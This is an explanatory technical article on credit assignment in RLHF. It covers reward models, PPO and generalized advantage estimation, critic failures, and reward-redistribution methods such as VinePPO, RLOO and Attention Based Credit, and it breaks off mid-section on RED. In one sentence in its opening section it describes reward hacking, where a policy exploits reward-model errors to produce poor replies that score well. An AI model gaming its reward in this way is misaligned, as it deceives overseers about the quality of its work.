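# Credit assignment under a single end-of-reply reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback

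## How one score for a whole reply becomes an update to every token

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a reply often runs to hundreds of tokens. People compare finished replies, and a second model, trained on these comparisons, gives each reply a single score. But the training algorithm adjusts the probability of each token, so it needs a number for each one. Credit assignment means working out how much each token contributed to the score.

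### Where the score comes from

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, people picked the best of four responses to the same input. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the approach to a broad range of requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), producing OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies that contractors had written. Labelers then ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ replies gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine replies give 36 comparisons.

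The pairs train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a finished reply and outputs one number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y^1$ to $y^2$ is

$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^1) - r(x,y^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

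A reply that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own replies averaged 0.

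Labelers compare replies without marking individual words, so a labeler who likes one sentence in a reply records the same preference as a labeler who likes all of it. The training data therefore doesn't directly record which tokens were responsible for the score, and any such information has to come from regularities across many comparisons.

In the last stage, the model under training writes new replies and the reward model scores them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm classically used in RLHF, then updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model under training is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. A policy trained only to raise the score tends to exploit errors in the reward model, producing poor replies that score well. This is known as reward exploitation or reward hacking. To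 limit it, developers penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before RLHF.

### One action or hundreds

There are two ways to describe how the policy writes a reply. In the token-level view, it makes a series of decisions. The state before token $t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, and the action is the next token, $y_t$. The transition is deterministic because appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text.

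The other description is the "bandit" view, named after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout. In this view, the whole reply is a single action and the score is its reward. Ouyang and colleagues describe their own set-up as a bandit environment that presents a prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode.

The two views agree about probabilities. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

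$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

Making a reply more likely means making its tokens more likely, each in its place. The bandit view treats the whole reply as one action with one reward, so every token's term in the sum must get the same multiplier.

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a central mismatch in standard RLHF, because PPO is designed for multi-step problems but developers give it a reward from a one-step problem. The paper also cites researchers who accept the same description but conclude instead that PPO is the wrong tool, since a simpler algorithm is enough when the reward covers the whole reply and the transitions are deterministic.

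### What PPO receives

PPO needs a reward at every token. Zhong and colleagues write down what open-source implementations supply:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} & t < T \\[2ex] R - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} & t = T \end{cases}$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score for the finished reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The logarithmic term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies at every token, but the score is a sparse reward because it appears only at the last token.

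The per-token penalty makes the reward nonzero before the end of the reply, but it doesn't help with credit assignment because it doesn't depend on the reward model's score. Take a token to which the policy gives probability 0.5 and the reference model 0.25. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, the penalty is $0.02 \times \log 2$, or about 0.014, whether the reply scores +3 or −3. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also notes that the penalty is a regulariser and gives no information about how to raise the score.

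### Return, critic and advantage

The return from token $t$ is the sum of rewards from there to the end of the reply, $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. Many reinforcement learning problems also discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Language model training commonly sets $\gamma = 1$ because, as *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains, a discount would penalise long replies relative to short ones. If we leave the KL penalty aside, the return at every position is then the end-of-reply reward $R$.

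A return of 2 means little without knowing what was likely. That is the purpose of the critic (or value network), a second network that reads an unfinished reply and predicts its return, $V(s_t)$. Its usual starting point is a copy of the reward model, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes, with the output layer applied at any token instead of only at the end. The advantage of a token is how much better things turned out than the critic or some other baseline predicted, and it is the quantity that multiplies the token's gradient:

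$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The update raises a token's probability when $A_t$ is positive and lowers it when $A_t$ is negative, and a larger magnitude makes the push stronger. PPO adds a clip that removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set limit, which was 20% in Ouyang and colleagues' runs. The clip keeps steps small but doesn't alter which tokens get the credit, so credit assignment depends on how $A_t$ is estimated.

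The standard estimator comes from robot control. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from the one-step surprise, the change in the critic's prediction as one token arrives plus any reward paid there:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with the value after the final token set to zero. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up this surprise and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each step ahead:

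$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage reflects only the immediate change in the critic's prediction. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $\hat{A}_t = G_t - V(s_t)$, the actual return minus the prediction. Raising λ makes the estimates noisier, because each token's advantage includes more of the randomness in what follows, while lowering it relies more on the critic, whose errors bias the estimates. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous because even unlimited data will not remove it.

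Some methods drop the critic. REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies every token's gradient by the reply's return, usually after subtracting an average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several replies to the same prompt and uses their mean score as the baseline. If four replies score 2, 1, 1 and 0, every token of the first gets an advantage of +1 and every token of the last gets −1 (before any rescaling). Giving every token in a reply the same advantage applies the bandit view. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls this a crude approximation but says it works for shorter texts.

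### A critic that predicts the same value everywhere

PPO looks finer-grained than this, because its formula produces a separate advantage for each token. How much finer depends on the critic, and an extreme case makes the dependence plain. Suppose the critic predicts the same value $V$ at every position, and leave out the KL penalty. Every surprise before the last token is $0 + V - V = 0$. The last one is $R - V$. A token $k$ steps before the end therefore gets

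$$\hat{A} = \lambda^k \times (R - V).$$

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, give a general expansion of GAE for a reward paid only at the end, and this formula is what remains of it when the critic is flat. The factor $\lambda^k$ takes these values:

| Steps before the end ($k$) | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
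| 500 | 0.000000000007 | 0.007 | 1 |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the first column's setting, $\lambda = 0.95$, as a common default for language models. At that setting, the signal halves about every 13 or 14 tokens back from the end, so the opening sentence of a 500-token reply gets essentially none. At $\lambda = 1$, every token gets the full signal, so with a flat critic neither setting distributes the score according to what the tokens contributed.

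In this example, the critic carries some information. A four-token reply scores $R = 1$, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 before the four tokens, so its prediction rises by 0.4 when the second token arrives. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantages are 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.1, and the second token stands out. At $\lambda = 0.95$ they are 0.47, 0.49, 0.10 and 0.10. At $\lambda = 1$ they are 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so the first token shares the credit for a rise it didn't cause. All the token-level information comes from changes in the critic's prediction, and $\lambda$ determines how much of each change is also credited to earlier tokens.

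The critic has to learn those movements from the same single score. Under $\lambda = 1$, its training target is the return, which is identical at every position of a given reply, so it can tell a good opening from a bad one only by comparing many replies. A lower λ weakens even that target, because the final reward then reaches it at token $t$ multiplied by $\lambda^{T-t}$, the same fading factor as above. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and proposes $\lambda = 1$ for training the critic and a separate value, such as 0.95, for updating the policy. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) instead sets the policy's λ to $1 - 1/(\alpha L)$, where $L$ is the reply's length. The first token's weight on the final surprise then stays near $e^{-1/\alpha}$ however long the reply is, or about 8% at the paper's preferred $\alpha =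 0.4$.

### Delay and attribution

Both proposals control how much of the score reaches an early token, but neither identifies which early token deserves it. Researchers often use "credit assignment" for either of these two problems. Schulman and colleagues use the term for the long delay between an action and its effect on reward. A paragraph later, however, they blame the noise in gradient estimates on the effect of one action being mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it.

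Delay is the easier of the two problems in RLHF. The reply is complete and scored before any update happens, so the model never has to learn before the reward arrives. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the first token receives the full score. The delay does harm only when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the critic is poor.

Even when the reward reaches every token without delay, as it does at $\lambda = 1$ with a flat critic, we still don't know which tokens earned it. Giving out the reward earlier doesn't solve this by itself. If the developer split a 100-token reply's score into 100 equal parts and gave one at each token, the reward would be dense, meaning that it arrives at many or all tokens, but it would contain no more information than before.

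The token-level view does give "which tokens earned it" an exact meaning. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the true average score of replies that the current policy would write from state $s$. Because transitions are deterministic, and again without the KL penalty, the true advantage of a token before the end is

$$A^\pi(s_t, y_t) = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t),$$

the amount by which adding the token changes the expected final score. One can estimate this by brute force: stop at a point in the reply, let the policy finish it many times, average the scores, and repeat a little further on. Wang and colleagues did so on mathematics problems, where the score is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one solution the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 across a step that wrongly claimed "The only solution is x=0" (the trained critic registered a slight rise). The price is steep. They budgeted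 128 continuations at each of nine points, which is 1,152 extra completions to examine one reply, and that still locates the damage only to within a tenth of its length.

Even this answer depends on the policy. A wrong step lowers the expected score only slightly if the model usually goes on to correct it, but a lot if it never does, so the same token can deserve different credit at different stages of training. Zhang adds that the result also depends on which alternative the token is compared with. The score being divided comes from the reward model and includes its errors, so even perfect attribution would find the tokens that produced the score, which may not be the tokens that made the reply good.

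Uniform credit still teaches the model something about individual tokens. Schulman and colleagues show that the $\lambda = 1$ estimator gives the right gradient on average, however inaccurate the critic is. A phrase that tends to raise the score appears more often in replies with positive advantages, so its updates add up over many replies, while the updates to an irrelevant comma go in both directions and cancel. Without per-token attribution, the gradient estimates are noisier, so training needs more samples. Whether this is a serious problem at the length of an ordinary chat reply is an empirical question.

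Many researchers have tried to solve this problem. The latest version of Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 31, 2026, of which 56 propose core methods for credit assignment in language models and 13 do closely related work. Zhang screened 92 records by explicit rules but doesn't claim a systematic review, so the counts are only a rough guide to how much work exists. Of the core methods, 21 concern reasoning within a single reply, 31 concern agents or a mixture of the two, and 4 concern several agents working together. Zhang puts methods built for RLHF on chat replies under reasoning rather than in their own category.

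Length explains much of the shift. Zhang puts early RLHF replies at around 500 tokens and replies to hard competition mathematics problems at 10,000 to more than 30,000. An agent that browses the web or repairs software can take over a hundred turns and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more before it receives a single success-or-failure score. If the attempt fails, uniform credit penalizes one wrong tool call at turn 3 as much as the dozens of correct actions that follow it.

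## Whether the single score makes training slow or unstable

Only the critic in PPO can separate one token's contribution from another's. If it does this badly, relying on a single score could make training slower or less stable than it would be with better credit assignment. There is strong evidence that critics are poor, but much weaker evidence that this matters for ordinary chat replies.

Within one reply, the critic is the only source of token-level credit. But over many replies, giving every token in a reply the same credit still gradually teaches the model which phrases tend to raise the score, so the model can learn about individual tokens without a working critic, but it needs more replies to do so.

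### How well critics rank steps

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested the critic directly. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems, where a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the model finish it 256 times and counted the successes. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. The critic's accuracy stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing, for most of training and improved only slightly.

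Explained variance, the usual diagnostic, didn't reveal the problem. It measures the share of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can reach such figures by separating easy problems from hard ones, without separating good steps from bad ones. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) observed this split in another model, whose critic got better at distinguishing successful replies from failed ones as training went on, while its predictions varied less within each reply.

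Wang and colleagues also used an easier test, which checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the right direction between two neighbouring points of a solution. The critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint they examined and 45.91% at the last.

Making an ordinary critic larger doesn't seem to help. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) froze a policy and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems, using ten random seeds for each size. Errors were similar at every size but varied sharply between seeds. The researchers use complexity theory to argue that an ordinary critic predicts in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and some value functions probably need more sequential computation than that, however wide the network is. Their proof concerns specially constructed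 decision problems, so it doesn't establish that everyday mathematics replies are this hard to evaluate. Still, critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10 did improve more reliably with size, as the theory suggests.

### Why the predictions flatten

Li and colleagues call the pattern value flattening: the true chance of success jumps up and down within a reply while the critic's prediction hardly moves. They trace part of it to the critic's own training loss. With λ = 1 and no KL penalty, the target at all $T$ positions of a reply is the same final reward $R$. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ the average prediction over the reply. Each error splits into two parts, $R - v_t = (R - \bar v) + (\bar v - v_t)$. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the cross term disappears when we square and average over the positions:

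$$\operatorname{mean}_t\,(R - v_t)^2 \;=\; (R - \bar v)^2 \;+\; \operatorname{mean}_t\,(\bar v - v_t)^2.$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the reply, so the loss penalises any variation. Suppose the critic predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at three positions of a reply that earns $R = 1$. The squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The mean prediction of 0.5 accounts for 0.25 of this and the variance for the other 0.06. A critic that predicted 0.5 throughout would have a lower loss of 0.25, even if 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 were the true chances of success. The constant prediction also lowers the loss by 0.06 if the reply fails and earns $R = 0$.

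With unlimited data, the critic would learn to vary its predictions within a reply, because squared error over all the replies that pass through a given state is lowest when the prediction equals the true average return. But a particular opening of several hundred tokens almost never occurs twice. The critic sees one outcome for it and has to generalise from similar openings, while every reply pushes the critic towards a flat prediction.

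Li and colleagues point to a second cause. Neighbouring states differ by a single token, so they have nearly the same internal representation, and training on them changes the critic's weights in nearly the same direction. Thousands of such updates per reply tend to make the critic's predictions for neighbouring states more alike. The effect also appeared in a simulated maze where the true values are known, with predictions becoming smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

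One proposed remedy, SP³O, changes PPO only by training the critic at three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the reply, with a fourth at 95% for replies of 6,144 tokens or more. The critic still makes predictions at every position. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.60% with PPO to 45.57% with SP³O for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 48.50% to 50.51% for an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 39.26% and 47.91% respectively.

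The explanation does not fully account for why the fix works. Three randomly placed positions gave 36.59%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, although they also limit the variance penalty to three predictions. The random positions are also unlikely to be close together. If they are drawn uniformly, the closest two are on average an eighth of the reply apart. Fixing the positions, or reliably covering the end of the reply, must therefore matter as well. Leaving out the extra position at 95% lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points but raised the rate of repetitive output from 1.12% to 18.33%.

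### What better estimates are worth

A poor critic need not do much damage, since at λ = 1 the average gradient is right however inaccurate the critic is. The critic then acts as a baseline $b(s)$ that doesn't depend on the chosen token, and it drops out because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1:

$$\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

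Li and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, but reply that a real update uses a finite batch, in which the critic's errors don't cancel. These errors can also change which tokens PPO clips. So a bad critic adds noise, and the way to measure its effect is to replace the critic and observe how training changes.

In VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic's prediction at each step of a solution with the average reward of nine continuations sampled from the model at that point. If three of nine continuations succeed when started before a step and eight of nine succeed when started after it, every token in that step gets the difference, 5/9, as its advantage. The average rewards are noisy estimates (at a true value of 0.5, nine samples have a standard error of about 0.17), but they are unbiased.

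VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and other baselines on two mathematics datasets with two model sizes. PPO and VinePPO ran with the same settings apart from the advantage estimates, so the difference between their results is good evidence that poor credit assignment limited PPO's performance. Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion one, because generating text is slow. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer iterations for the larger model and 9 times fewer for the smaller, so total running time fell by factors of about 1.5 and 3. It also needs no critic, which takes 112 GB of memory for the 7-billion-parameter model.

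Wang and colleagues kept a critic but changed what it outputs. When the reward is 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives an exact expression for how a token $y_t$ changes the chance of success:

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log \frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(y_t \mid s_t, R=0)}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A token that is twice as common in continuations that succeed as in those that fail doubles the odds of success, raising a 50% chance to 67%. The TPPO critic therefore outputs an increment at each token and sums them. Mathematics scores rose by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO for models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. It's hard to credit all of that gain to better attribution, though, because in a controlled comparison with a frozen policy, the new critic got the direction of change right 52.71% of the time, against 50.70% for a standard critic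 with the same loss. Either this two-point advantage adds up over thousands of tokens, or the new critic helps in some other way.

Better credit assignment also requires that some attempts earn a reward. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small model a path-finding puzzle on a graph with ten branches of ten nodes. No continuation from any point found the right path, so every estimated value was zero and VinePPO learned nothing. Mixing easier graphs into the training data solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. On a small graph that the model could already solve about 20% of the time, VinePPO converged in fewer iterations than a version of GRPO, but each iteration took roughly five times as long. Zero reward signal is less likely to be a problem in RLHF, where a reward model usually gives different scores even to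 two bad replies.

All these measurements come from tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics. One wrong step in such a task can lower the chance of success from near 1 to near 0, which makes a flat critic very wrong. A reward model's score for a chat reply may build up more gradually. VinePPO doesn't require checkable answers, since a reward model could score the continuations, but Kazemnejad and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

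### Longer replies and the late reward

If the single score causes instability, training should become less stable as replies get longer. Chan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the score. They forced the reviews into four length ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. When the whole score was given at the last token, training was less stable for longer reviews, and runs often found a good policy and then lost it. Average performance fell because more runs failed, while the runs that didn't fail did about as well as those with short reviews.

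They also tried dividing the score evenly over the tokens. Those runs stayed stable at every length, as did runs that used Attention Based Credit, their method for giving some tokens a larger share. Dividing the score evenly doesn't show which tokens earned it, so its success is evidence about the effect of delaying the reward, not the effect of crediting the right tokens.

Dividing the score among the reply's tokens could help when λ is below 1. Take a 150-token reply, the common setting λ = 0.95 and a critic that predicts zero everywhere. If the whole score comes at the end, the first token's advantage is $0.95^{149}$ of the score, or about 0.05%. If the score is divided evenly, the first token's advantage is its own share plus a shrinking fraction of each later share, which adds up to about 13% of the score. At λ = 1, its advantage is the full score in both cases.

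Chan and colleagues did not tune extensively, and they acknowledge that other settings might have fixed the sparse-reward runs. Compared with the sparse reward, dividing the reward evenly gave a lower average reward during training on the film-review task (6.60 against 7.21), the same on summarisation and a higher one on dialogue (6.44 against 5.78).

Yuan and colleagues found a different source of instability in long mathematics solutions: PPO's replies shrank soon after training began, and accuracy fell with them. They traced this to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished text, so it gives low scores to early, incomplete text, and its predictions rise along the reply whatever the tokens are. Each rise is treated as a positive prediction error and adds to the advantages of the tokens before it. Early tokens therefore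 get too much credit, which Yuan and colleagues say pushes the policy towards short replies. Wrong token-level credit of this kind can be worse than none. Training the critic on a fixed policy before starting PPO stopped the collapse. Together with separate λ values for critic and policy, it raised accuracy on a hard mathematics exam from 5.6% to 41.9%.

### The case for treating a reply as one action

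*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) raises the main objection to this argument, which is that RLHF doesn't need token-level credit. Appending a token has a deterministic effect and only the finished reply earns a real reward, so they treat the entire reply as one action, as in the bandit view. They also argue that noisy gradients, the reason for using a critic, are a minor problem in RLHF. Training starts from a pretrained language model that already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, rather than from a random policy as in traditional reinforcement learning.

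Even when transitions are deterministic, one can still ask which step was the mistake, as with turns in a maze. How a half-written reply will end is uncertain because it depends on the policy's own later choices, and the bandit view doesn't remove that uncertainty. The claim about noise is easier to test. Ahmadian and colleagues ran PPO on dialogue data with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward was lower at smaller values of λ, where training relies more on the critic.

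They then compared PPO with simpler algorithms. Their version of REINFORCE uses a moving average of past rewards as its baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples $k$ replies to each prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\Big]\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x).$$

If four replies score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first gets 2 − 2/3 = 1.33, the middle two get 0 and the last gets −1.33. Leaving a reply out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. The comparison also included "vanilla policy gradient", which is PPO with λ = 1 and without the clip. It treats each token as an action and still has a learned baseline. GPT-4 judged the results against reference replies, giving these win rates in per cent:

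| Method | Action | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | whole reply | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, $k=2$ | whole reply | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, $k=4$ | whole reply | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points. Vanilla policy gradient already had most of that lead, and the range of 3.2 to 20.3 points in Ahmadian and colleagues' introduction refers to that method. Moving from partial to whole replies adds only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, and that step also replaces a learned baseline with a moving average. None of the methods had accurate token-level credit, so the experiment shows that these critics weren't worth having, not that such credit would be useless.

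The replies were also short. On the Llama dialogue task, they averaged 47 tokens with REINFORCE and only 16.5 with PPO. PPO's replies look like the shrinkage Yuan and colleagues describe, so the 23-point gap may partly reflect a PPO run that went wrong. With solutions thousands of tokens long, Yuan and colleagues got the opposite result for λ. When they kept the critic's λ at 1, accuracy was 41.9% with a policy λ of 0.99 and 29.4% with a policy λ of 1. Noise that is harmless in a 50-token reply may therefore cause problems in a reply of 5,000 tokens.

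Another explanation, from Kazemnejad and colleagues, is that simple methods match PPO because PPO's critic is so poor that discarding it doesn't hurt performance. VinePPO's lead over both GRPO and RLOO supports this explanation, at least in mathematics.

The closest test on human preferences is *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used PPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on the same kind of dialogue data as Ahmadian and colleagues. It compared the single score with credit divided by sentence, credit weighted by token, and the two combined. All three finer divisions ended with a higher average reward than the single score. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the combined version won about 53% of comparisons against the single score and lost 36.5%. The single-score runs didn't collapse, though. Under more aggressive training settings, token-level credit alone was more prone to early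 instability, while sentence-level credit stayed comparatively steady. Chen and colleagues attribute much of RLHF's instability to the single score, but they also conclude that dividing a noisy judgement of a whole reply too finely amplifies the noise.

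## Spreading the score over the tokens, and the effect on reward exploitation

Reward redistribution divides a reply's score among its tokens while keeping the total fixed. The simplest form, an even split, provides reward earlier but doesn't identify which tokens were responsible for the score. Other methods aim to do both by using additional information from the reward model.

### Attention as a measure of credit

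Attention Based Credit (ABC), the method of Chan and colleagues, uses attention weights that the reward model already computes. A reward model is usually a transformer, a network in which each position in a text gathers information from other positions. It weights this information by attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The model computes its score at the last position, so ABC takes that position's attention weights in the last layer and averages them over the layer's heads, which are parallel sets of weights. It then discards the weights on the prompt and rescales the rest so that the weights on the reply, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_T$, sum to 1.

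Each token's reward is its weight times the score $R$. If a four-token reply scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the tokens get 0.2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2. A mixing weight β between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the β of the KL penalty) then combines these shares with the original reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \beta\,\alpha_t R & t < T \\ \beta\,\alpha_T R + (1-\beta) R & t = T \end{cases}$$

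At β = 0.5 the token rewards in the example become 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 1.1, which still add up to 2. The method needs almost no extra computation, but the policy and the reward model must split text into the same tokens.

Chan and colleagues tested ABC with PPO on three tasks: film reviews written by GPT-2, summaries of Reddit posts by a 6-billion-parameter model, and answers to single requests by a 7-billion-parameter model. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later ran the same comparison in *SCAR* while testing their own method, and Zhang (2025) gives the full results in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*. The first three rows below are averages during training, and the last three are averages on test prompts after training. The two summarisation experiments used different models, so scores are comparable only within a row.

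| Experiment | Sparse | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Chan and colleagues | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, Chan and colleagues | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Film reviews, Zhang | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 |
| Summaries, Zhang | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 |
| Dialogue, Zhang | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 |

Replacing the sparse reward with an even split across the tokens changes only when the reward arrives. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue runs, this change accounted for 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain. But the even split didn't have a consistent effect. In the first set of experiments it hurt results on film reviews and helped in dialogue, and in the second it did the opposite.

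ABC differs from an even split only in the share of the score each token gets, and it did better in all six rows, sometimes narrowly. A control experiment on film reviews also suggests that the reward model's attention contains useful information. When Chan and colleagues used the policy's attention instead, the reward was only slightly higher than with an even split and about the same as with the sparse reward.

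Chan and colleagues also compared dialogue answers using AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model chooses between two answers. The language model chose the ABC model's answer over the sparse-reward model's 69.32% of the time. They suggest that the critic learned faster with ABC, since its training loss was much lower. The lower loss is weak evidence of faster learning, because ABC also makes the returns smaller. In the four-token example with β = 1, the returns are 2.0, 1.8, 0.6 and 0.2, instead of 2 at every position. A critic that had learned nothing and always predicted zero would have an average squared error of 1.91 with ABC and 4 with the sparse reward.

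Attention is also a rough guide to credit. By the last layer, each position contains information from other tokens, so a large weight on a full stop may reflect the whole sentence before it. Cao and colleagues show a film review in which ABC gives a large share of the score to the final full stop and almost nothing to the important words earlier. And because attention is never negative, every token's reward has the same sign as the score. If a reply scores −2, the token with the most attention gets the largest penalty, even if it was the best part of the reply.

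### Whether the best policy stays the same

Chan and colleagues argue that ABC is safe to use because any policy that is optimal for its rewards is also optimal for the original score. Their proof relies on potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. One attaches a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and adds a reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

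$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding this reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. With $\gamma = 1$, the additions along a reply sum to the final potential minus the initial one. If every finished reply has potential zero, the total rewards of all replies to a prompt change by the same amount, so the ranking of replies stays the same.

ABC doesn't quite fit this theorem. Its potential is the part of the score already assigned, $\Phi(s_t) = R\sum_{i<t}\alpha_i$. This isn't a function of the unfinished reply alone, because $R$ and the weights depend on the finished reply, and a policy that samples its tokens can finish the same opening in many ways. The potential also ends at $R$ instead of zero.

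The conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. ABC's rewards for a reply add up to $R$, so with $\gamma = 1$ every policy has the same expected total as before. This argument also covers β = 1, which Chan and colleagues' proof excludes. It would not cover adding the shares to the original reward, at least when there is a KL penalty, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the strength of the penalty.

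But even if the best policy is the same, the updates may not lead towards it. PPO credits a token with the rewards from that token onwards. Leaving out earlier rewards is normally harmless because a token can't affect them. With ABC it can, since the first token's reward is a fraction of a score that the last token helped to determine. Suppose the last token in the example decided whether the reply scored 2 or 0. Its return would change by only 0.2, a tenth of the real difference, while its KL penalty would stay the same size.

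The update can even favour the lower-scoring reply. Suppose one possible last token leads to a score of 2 and gets an attention weight of 0.1, while another leads to a score of 1 and gets a weight of 0.5. At β = 1, their returns are 0.2 and 0.5, so training favours the second. At β = 0.5, the returns are 1.1 and 0.75, so training favours the first. The example is invented, and the film-review runs showed no sign of this problem, since reward rose steadily as Chan and colleagues increased β.

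### Paying for changes in the score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid this problem by paying each token only for what has happened so far. RED (for "reward redistribution") applies the reward model's output layer at every position and pays each token the resulting change in the score:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

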